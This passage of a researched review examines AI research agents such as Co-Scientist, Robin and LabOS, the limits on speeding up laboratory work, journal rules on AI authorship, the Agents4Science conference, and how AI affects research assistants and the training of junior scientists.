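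Kyle Swanson, a computer science graduate student, led the study, and Pak and Stanford's James Zou were its senior authors, according to Stanford (2025). The agents supplied knowledge that Swanson might otherwise have needed from several specialists. They did not replace Pak, who runs a protein science group and had the laboratory to test the designs.

### Co-Scientist's drugs for leukaemia

Co-Scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe six kinds of agent working under a supervisor. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) groups them into three phases:

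| Phase | Agents' work |
|---|---|
| Generate | Propose hypotheses from the literature; group similar ones together |
| Debate | Review each hypothesis for errors and novelty; rank hypotheses through simulated debates between pairs |
| Evolve | Combine and improve the leading hypotheses; summarise the lessons of the debates and write a report |

The report can also suggest human experts to contact, so the system may help a scientist find a new collaborator.

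Biomedical experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals and preferred Co-Scientist's. But its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best, and ranking the systems at random would give 2.5.

Cancer specialists reviewed 30 approved drugs that Co-Scientist had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and picked five for laboratory tests. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. One of those three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients.

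Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-cancerous cells. However, two other types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would also harm non-cancerous cells.

Co-Scientist also suggested seven drug combinations, and in two of them the drugs reinforced each other's effect in both cell types tested. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts selected three of the targets Co-Scientist proposed, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature liver tissue grown from human cells.

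An expert spent less than an hour writing the request for leukaemia drug combinations, and choosing among the results took about three hours. The scientists involved thought the same work would otherwise have taken days or weeks. These times exclude the laboratory experiments.

Of the 51 authors, 43 work for Google, and most of them built, tested or managed the software. The other eight come from universities, a hospital and a biotechnology company. The first version of the paper, in February 2025, had 34 authors. Neither total measures how many people a laboratory needs to use Co-Scientist. Some of those who made the experiments possible are credited only in the acknowledgements. The company Signios Biosciences helped in the laboratory, and a Stanford research group supplied the leukaemia cells.

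### Robin and the retina

The AI system Robin needs only the name of a disease to start. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data.

After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten possible mechanisms of the disease and a way to study each. It gave the top rank to a test of whether drugs help cells at the back of the eye take in and clear away waste. It then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs, and an LLM judge ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

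The researchers tested the top five candidates and gave the data to Finch. One, a compound called Y-27632, improved the cells' uptake. Robin suggested measuring which genes it affected, and the researchers did so. They also tested ten drugs from a second list. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, another eye disease.

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the experiment put the increase at 1.75-fold. Finch's results can vary between runs on the same data, so Robin can run it ten times and look for a consensus. Repeating the analysis does not correct a questionable choice that recurs in every run, but a person who knows the method may notice it.

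Robin's idea built on a published paper it had found in which Y-27632 helped similar cells. FutureHouse said that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed this class of drugs for the dry form of the disease, but acknowledged that the idea was not a bold leap, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. FutureHouse (2025) later reported further support from human retinal stem cells. The drug still needs preclinical tests and trials in patients.

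Nine of the preprint's ten authors list FutureHouse as an affiliation. The human work included choosing which candidates to test, growing the cells, running the instruments and preparing the genetic data for Finch. Experts in the field also had to write Finch's instructions carefully to get reliable results. Robin had recommended testing the cells with retinal fragments, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because these were available. Robin outlined each experiment but did not provide a protocol that someone could follow exactly.

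### Two days for an idea that took years to establish

Co-Scientist's best-known test concerned bacteria that acquire new DNA, including genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that behave like parasites of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. O'Hare explains in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that these pieces of DNA build their own heads but have no tails, yet they occur in more than 200 bacterial species.

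The Imperial team found that cf-PICIs, a type of mobile DNA found in bacteria, take tails from different phages. Because the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, taking a new one lets the DNA reach new species. Before publishing this, the researchers asked Google's AI Co-Scientist how the DNA spreads so widely. About two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their explanation.

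Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the researchers gave Google's AI co-scientist their question, an introduction and a list of references. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* adds that it could search the web and databases, and that it used private documents the researchers submitted. It did not have the team's unpublished results but, according to a *New Scientist* passage quoted by a reader on Slashdot, it did have their 2023 paper on how this DNA steals phage tails. The remaining step was to infer that the tails could come from a much wider range of phages. Penadés has said that all the necessary pieces had already been published, but in different places.

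Reports often exaggerate the saving by comparing these two days with ten years of human work. The team had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years, but discovered this family of DNA only in 2023. The researchers also spent much of their time on experiments that showed the explanation was right. Co-Scientist did none of these, and without them nobody would have known its first choice was correct.

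Costa's own estimate, in Science and Technology Daily's *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (2026), is more modest. If a discovery is a 100-metre race, a scientist with an AI assistant might start at the 30-metre mark. The comparison also led to another joint project. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer*, by Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, has 13 authors from Imperial and Google, and the experiments appeared in a separate paper.

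### Why the bench still needs people

Faster thinking leaves laboratory work as a larger share of a project. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, calculate a project's length as

total time = (time that AI can shorten ÷ speed-up) + time that nothing can shorten

One example is a three-year project with 24 months of reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of experiments. Three of those 12 months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as the growth of cells or animals.

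| Speed-up | Total months | Share spent on experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 33% |
| Desk work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 50% |
| Desk work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 98% |
| Desk work 100 times and experiments 25 times as fast | 3.6 | 93% |

The two largest speed-ups are assumptions based on impressive results for particular tasks. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought a speed-up of 25 was too optimistic for experiments. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

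Waiting delays a project but doesn't necessarily require more people. The retinal cells in Robin's tests had to grow undisturbed for a week, during which a researcher could prepare something else. Manual work is what keeps people on the team, and AI's instructions are often not good enough to make it easy.

Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, told Science and Technology Daily that AI-generated protocols can look complete and still be unreliable. He compared using them to an inexperienced cook making a soufflé from a recipe. An experienced biologist can tell when cells look unhealthy or a step needs changing, even if that is not in the protocol. In July 2026, Biomni, a system from the company Phylo, planned an entire experiment to insert DNA into a small ring of genetic material, including how to check the result. People still had to carry out the experiment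 and deal with anything the plan did not cover.

Ryan Kosai, chief technology officer of the laboratory software company Potato, told R&D World that being only 95% correct about volumes can invalidate an experiment. If a protocol has 20 volumes and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Potato therefore leaves volume calculations to conventional software and uses the LLM for ideas and literature.

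Even with a protocol, researchers may also need collaborators for equipment, materials or access to patients. Google needed leukaemia cells from another laboratory, and a clinical researcher may need a hospital partner. Dependence on others for equipment and materials may help explain why solo papers have not rebounded in chemistry and physics.

### Smart glasses and robots

*LabOS* (Cong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects a group of AI agents to smart glasses. The agents propose and plan experiments. The person at the bench remains in control, while a vision system watches them work, gives instructions and warns of mistakes.

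In one project, an agent suggested targeting a protein to help immune cells attack tumours, and researchers confirmed the protein's role in a laboratory test. In another, people wore glasses connected to LabOS while engineering stem cells, and the system pointed out breaches of sterile technique and incorrect incubation times. According to Scripps AI Enablement, LabOS's vision model was more than 90% accurate at detecting errors in laboratory videos it had not been trained on.

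AI help of this kind could replace an experienced colleague who stands beside a beginner, but not the beginner. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted similar help. One imagined a camera that would watch things she was too busy to look at. AI could also notice an incubator door left open in another room. People in a laboratory do these small favours for one another.

Building such systems takes a varied team. The LabOS preprint has 20 authors, from fields including genetics, pathology and electrical engineering. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), which describes a system that uses mixed-reality goggles, credits 12 people, only two of whom carried out the experiments. The ratio might be very different in a laboratory that bought such a system instead of building it.

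Robots can take over the physical work too, mainly when it is repetitive. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days. One person, taking half a day per experiment, would have needed 344 days. Another robotic system cut the time to make 20 compounds from 120 hours to 72, a much smaller gain. Scientists who use automated or remote laboratories report that problems are hard to fix from a distance and that changing direction is difficult, which is a serious drawback for exploratory research. A robot that repeats one procedure thousands of times also costs too much for a group that needs the procedure only twice.

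Neither Co-Scientist nor Robin controlled a robotic laboratory in its published tests. Both *Nature* papers call for closer links with automated laboratories, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

### Whether more ideas require more hands

AI can produce hypotheses much faster than people can test them. Besides the correct explanation, Co-Scientist gave Penadés four others that made sense. In an interview quoted in *Ay ay ay AI*, he says one was new to his team, which is now working on it. Dewpoint Therapeutics was trying to dissolve certain clusters of molecules in cells, and Co-Scientist suggested sticking them together instead. Each idea could become a new project for someone at the bench, and scientists who use Google's Gemini already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

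But AI can also reduce the testing needed for each discovery, if it is good at choosing what to test:

laboratory work = discoveries sought × tests per discovery × work per test

If one idea in 20 succeeds and each test takes two weeks, a discovery takes 40 weeks of laboratory work on average. If AI's suggestions succeed one time in five, the average falls to ten weeks. The laboratory would then need more people only if it sought more than four times as many discoveries.

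The published tests cannot show whether AI improves the success rate this much. Three of Co-Scientist's first five leukaemia drugs worked, as did one of the next three, but human experts had helped choose them, and nobody tested a comparable set that experts had picked without AI. Testing more drugs also does not always take proportionally more work. Robin's researchers grew cells in plates with 96 wells, so one person might need only a little longer to add five drugs to an experiment.

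The number of people a project needs depends heavily on how much work each test takes. A laboratory can screen dozens of drugs on cells with few extra staff, but following up even one in animals or patients may take a large group. Some specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold's release, an example of better predictions increasing the demand for people. If laboratories instead buy the extra work from companies, as Google partly did, more people could contribute to a project without being added as authors.

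## Credit for work done by AI, and the training of junior researchers

Almost no journal accepts AI as an author, however much it contributed, so one person can now be the only author of a project that once needed several people. Many of the tasks this person gives to AI used to go to students and assistants, who learned to do research by doing them.

### Why journals do not accept AI as an author

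Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the design, data or interpretation, draft or critically review the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the whole work. An LLM can analyse data and draft text, but ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In January 2026 ICMJE added a separate section on AI, which also tells authors not to cite AI as an author.

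Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, sorts uses of AI by risk in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026).

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Green: permitted | Polishing the language, cleaning data, comparing possible methods |
| Amber: permitted if a person checks the work and discloses the use | Suggesting experiments or statistical tests, finding patterns in data, heavy editing |
| Red: not permitted | Naming AI as an author, presenting its hypotheses or conclusions as a person's, using it for the core reasoning without disclosure |

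The green and amber levels cover much of a coauthor's work, so a researcher can hand all of that work to AI and still publish alone. It is less clear whether the publisher would accept a paper whose author openly says AI did the core reasoning, because another of its principles is that AI must not determine conclusions.

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend excluding AI from authorship by distinguishing causing something from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, we don't blame the child, who cannot yet act on moral principles, but we may blame a parent who should have been watching. Similarly, an AI agent can cause an error in a paper, but only the researcher who used it can be at fault. Resnik and colleagues think current AI lacks the understanding and motivation that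 moral responsibility requires, although they acknowledge that some philosophers require less. They add that authors must consent to publication, which AI cannot do for the same reason.

Part of their argument doesn't depend on any view about machine morality. If the data turn out to be wrong, someone has to answer questions, correct or retract the paper, and perhaps face a misconduct inquiry. A model cannot do any of this, and its maker may have withdrawn it by then.

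### The case for listing AI

ICMJE's well-known rule that authors must be accountable for the whole paper may exclude too many people. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that many human authors cannot meet this requirement either. A statistician on a large medical trial may not understand the biology, and sometimes nobody on the team understands every part. If journals dropped the requirement, Levy thinks AI might already qualify as an author. If they enforced it strictly, many people would lose their authorship. Journals could instead require each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would keep nearly all the human authors and still exclude AI. Levy's argument is therefore a better objection to ICMJE's wording than to excluding AI.

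Accurate credit is a stronger reason to list AI. Suppose an agent designs a study, runs it and writes the paper, and a scientist only reads the result and suggests small changes. The scientist has not done enough to be an author, so the paper has no eligible author. Resnik and colleagues would require the scientist to take a larger part from the start or, failing that, to audit the data or repeat an experiment. The extra work would make the paper more reliable, but the scientist would do some of it only to earn the credit.

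*Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025) argues that the ban on AI authorship encourages researchers to hide or play down what AI did. Disclosure could solve this without making AI an author, but many researchers do not disclose their use of AI. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) examined economics working papers and found that only about one in eight of those with AI-like prose disclosed using AI. Fourie's detector makes mistakes, but probably too few to explain such a low share. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent an identifier, like the serial number of a microscope, so that others can trace its errors across papers.

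### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, a conference held online on 22 October 2025, required an AI first author on every paper and made human coauthors optional. The organisers, from Stanford and the company Together AI, excluded papers that relied substantially on laboratory work by people. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe the submissions they received in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

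| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 315 |
| Complete, and reviewed by three LLMs | 253 |
| Also reviewed by a human expert | 79 |
| Accepted | 48 |

Authors had to estimate how much of the work AI had done on the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. AI did at least half of the work at every stage in 57% of the complete submissions, and the share was almost the same among accepted papers. It did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23% of the complete submissions and 15% of the accepted papers. By these figures, the organisers accepted about 12% of the papers that AI produced almost entirely and 21% of the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that people improved the work, but the difference could be due to chance because only about seven of the accepted papers were produced almost entirely by AI.

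People contributed more to the hypothesis and the experimental design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing. The estimates of AI's share may be too high, because authors had to show that AI had led the research.

Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports that one team worked with AI on towing data from San Francisco and found that waiving high fees helped people on low incomes keep their cars. But an automatic check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in about 56% of the conference's submissions. Authors complained that AI overstated weak results and struggled to come up with new experiments, and human reviewers found some papers technically correct but uncreative.

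The AI reviewers often disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results.

Listing AI as first author did not add anyone who could answer for these faults. Bianchi and colleagues say human coauthors must check references carefully. They also recommend that journals adopt a checklist like theirs to record what AI did at each stage. Such a checklist would work just as well if only people were listed as authors.

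### What a solo paper tells an employer

*Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (2026) has one author, Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington. He explains in the first footnote that Claude carried out the study under his direction and that ChatGPT replicated it independently. Fourie's study of assistants also has one author, although Gemini drafted the text, Claude edited it and GPT-6 Astra helped with the code. A person who had done as much work on either paper might well have been listed as a coauthor.

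A solo paper used to be good evidence that a job candidate could carry out every part of a project. Now it may show only that the candidate can direct and check an AI system, a useful but different skill. The author list is even less help in settling disputes over who had an idea, such as the one over the Navier–Stokes proofs.

The rules can also reward people for replacing a colleague with AI. Suppose two candidates each do half the work on four papers, one with a human coauthor and the other with AI. A committee that divides credit by the number of authors gives the first candidate credit for two papers and the second credit for four. Counting every paper in full gives the candidates equal credit, but it encourages gift authorship.

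A committee could read the disclosure statements, but candidates may fear that admitting to AI use will count against them. Fourie models an author's gain from disclosing as

b − (s/n)(1 − r)

Here b is the personal cost of hiding AI use, s is the loss of reputation if readers are certain that this author used it, n is the number of authors, and r is the probability that readers assign to AI use in a paper that does not mention it. A team's statement does not reveal which member used AI, so the loss is spread over n people. With b = 0.3, s = 1 and r = 0.4, a solo author would lose 0.3 by disclosing and so stays silent, while each member of a team of three gains 0.1 by disclosing. If r rises to 0.8 because readers assume that nearly everyone uses AI, silence does little to protect anyone's reputation, and the solo author discloses too.

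Solo authors seem to be at least as open about using AI as teams are. Among 16,300 economics papers published since 2022, solo papers disclosed AI use more often than team papers did. The difference disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist.

Employers and admissions committees rely heavily on recommendation letters to judge people at the start of a career. Wang (2025) warns in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* of "effort laundering", in which research assistants pass off AI's polished routine work as their own. In Wang's model of the job market for assistants who hope to enter a doctoral programme, a letter is therefore credible only if it describes creative work that the professor saw the assistant do.

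### What juniors learn from routine work

A doctoral student who joins an experienced researcher's project often begins by cleaning data, writing code or searching the literature, tasks that researchers also readily give to AI. Hao and colleagues found that natural science papers that use AI as a method have about a third fewer junior authors than papers that don't, though they looked mostly at older kinds of AI.

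Routine work teaches more than technique. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), juniors who work beside an expert learn which variables matter, what they can safely ignore, and how things fail in practice, which theory alone doesn't teach. A student who has merged two datasets badly and then found the mistake will know where to look when an AI agent makes the same one. Researchers who never do this work may be unable to check AI's output later, when fewer people can.

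Students need not do by hand everything that a machine can do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the same worry about lost experience but opposes keeping inefficient work just to preserve jobs. A supervisor could have a student clean a sample of the data, compare the result with the AI's version and explain the differences. The student would learn much of what they would from cleaning all the data, but the supervisor would have to plan training that used to happen in the course of producing the paper.

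### When training stops paying for itself

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, start from the fact that most trainees can't afford to buy an expert's time, so they do simple work in exchange for training. As Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI affects this exchange in two opposite ways. It raises the floor, which is the level a trainee has to reach to be more useful than AI alone. It can also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. If the ceiling is more than e (about 2.718) times the floor, training is certain to remain at least as profitable for the expert as before.

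A simplified version shows where e comes from. Let Y be the yearly output of a fully trained researcher, y the trainee's current yearly output, and r the rate at which both discount the future. Suppose that the professor keeps everything the trainee produces until training ends in τ years. A trainee who leaves now earns y a year, which is worth y/r. One who stays will earn Y a year later on, which is worth (Y/r)e^(−rτ) today. The trainee is just willing to stay when

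y = Y · e^(−rτ)

The professor therefore has to pass on knowledge gradually, so that the trainee's output grows at the rate r. If the trainee starts at an output of a, training takes ln(Y/a)/r years. The growth in output exactly offsets the discounting, so every year is worth a to the professor, and the total is

V = (a/r) · ln(Y/a)

This is largest when a = Y/e. A trainee who starts lower produces too little for too long, and one who starts higher is ready to leave too soon. If AI can already do more than Y/e, the professor has no use for a trainee who starts there and must begin at AI's level instead.

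The table uses a discount rate of 20%, which makes the best training period five years.

| | AI alone | Trained researcher | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 100 | – | 5.0 | 184 |
| AI does routine work | 60 | 100 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 153 |
| AI also helps experts somewhat | 60 | 130 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 232 |
| AI also helps experts a lot | 60 | 200 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 368 |
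| AI nearly matches experts | 90 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 47 |

In the third row, training is worth more than it was before AI even though the ratio is below e, so a ratio above e is sufficient for this result but not necessary. In the last row, a professor who must spend more than 47 on teaching would not take a trainee.

Rayo suggests that public grants or loans could sustain training, or that universities could teach students enough general principles to start above AI's level. Governments and foundations already pay for many doctoral places, so professors may keep training students whose labour is worth little to them. Rayo's model better fits paid research assistants and students whom a professor hires with a project grant.

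### Fewer students, less company or an earlier start

Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist, expects professors to hire far fewer students with their research grants. In his example in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming* (2026), a professor called Alice used to win five years of funding for a research plan and spend most of it on graduate students. Now she can give the plan to AI as a prompt. Lemire predicts that there will be many more solo authors, that smaller teams will succeed, and that people with access to the best AI will have an advantage over those with many well-paid students. He acknowledges that the total number of researchers could still grow if demand for research grows, but each project would have to cover much more ground.

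This prediction depends on AI being able to carry out a plan without much help. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran experiments well but did poorly once their first hypotheses failed. Laboratories also still need people at the bench. Lemire may be closer to the truth in mathematics and software, but he doesn't explain where the next Alice would learn to write a good plan.

Daniel Hook, chief scientific officer of the publishing group Holtzbrinck, fears that AI is leading researchers to prefer their own company. In *The Waymo effect*, published by Wonkhe in September 2026, he compares this to a trip to San Francisco, where he and a colleague he was meeting both loved the driverless taxis because they did not have to talk to a driver. A student who asks an LLM instead of a colleague gets an answer sooner but misses whatever else the colleague would have mentioned.

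The publication data do not yet show such a retreat. Social scientists who wrote with AI had more distinct coauthors than similar colleagues, and biomedical scientists worked more with people from other fields. But Hook is writing about habits, which could change long before author lists do, and publication data don't record casual conversations.

AI could also let junior researchers lead projects sooner. Kevin Barreto was an undergraduate when he used AI to solve an Erdős problem. Fourie cites work by Jiang and Wang which found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with research assistants and those without. That should help young researchers, who seldom have money for assistants. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) argues that society will highly value trustworthy people who can keep up with the machines and direct them. However, junior researchers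 who lead projects must be able to judge AI's work, and they may have had less chance to learn how.

### Assistants and doctoral students since ChatGPT

Economists usually thank their research assistants in print, so researchers can look for a decline in the use of assistants by checking acknowledgements. Fourie examined working papers from 23 universities, central banks and other institutions and found that the share crediting an assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026. Over the same period, the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six.

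He then compared papers by the same economist with and without a disclosure.

| Difference from papers without a disclosure | AI used for coding, data or analysis | AI used only for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Named assistants | +0.68 | −0.10 |
| Authors | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| Pages | +6.8 | +0.8 |

The differences in the last column could all be due to chance. Papers without a disclosure named 0.83 assistants on average, so economists who used AI for research tasks credited far more assistants on those papers than on their other papers. Fourie's explanation is that AI makes extra analyses easy, so projects grow and need more help, as the acceleration view predicts. But economists may also save AI for their most ambitious projects, which would have had more assistants anyway. A few papers with very long lists of assistants account for part of the result, and an acknowledgement does not show how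 many hours anyone worked.

Wallsten studied 11,718 papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists, and found that authors thanked an assistant in 40% of papers before ChatGPT and 37% afterwards. Among authors who published in both periods, the rate fell by three to five percentage points. Wallsten may have found a decline where Fourie did not because Wallsten's data begin in 2018 and Fourie's in 2022. Outside the series on statistical methods, the decline did not occur where authors disclosed more AI use, so AI may not be the cause. In the methods series, authors thanked an assistant in only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 and disclosed AI use in 8. AI replacing assistants would produce this pattern, but the numbers are tiny, and Wallsten noticed it only after looking through every series.

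Doctoral programmes have shrunk more clearly. *美国高校停招博士背后* (2026), a column in Caixin, reports that 55 leading American research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students over the past year, and that Dartmouth College suspended admissions to its mathematics doctorate on 10 November. In its title, the column attributes the decline to AI replacing research work, but its text also cites government cuts in research funding and companies commissioning fewer projects. Funding cuts alone could explain much of the fall.

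Students who do get a place are giving AI more of the writing. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) found AI-generated text in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations from 2026, up from none before 2023. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. According to China Science Daily's *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (2026), the test covered only the abstracts, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the chapters.

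Among graduates who also earned their first degree in the United States, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to take an academic job and 16% more likely to go into industry. Gross and colleagues cannot tell whether relying on AI left these graduates less prepared for research. Gross points out that students who already plan to leave academia may be more willing to let AI write for them, because their future employers are unlikely to judge them by their dissertations.
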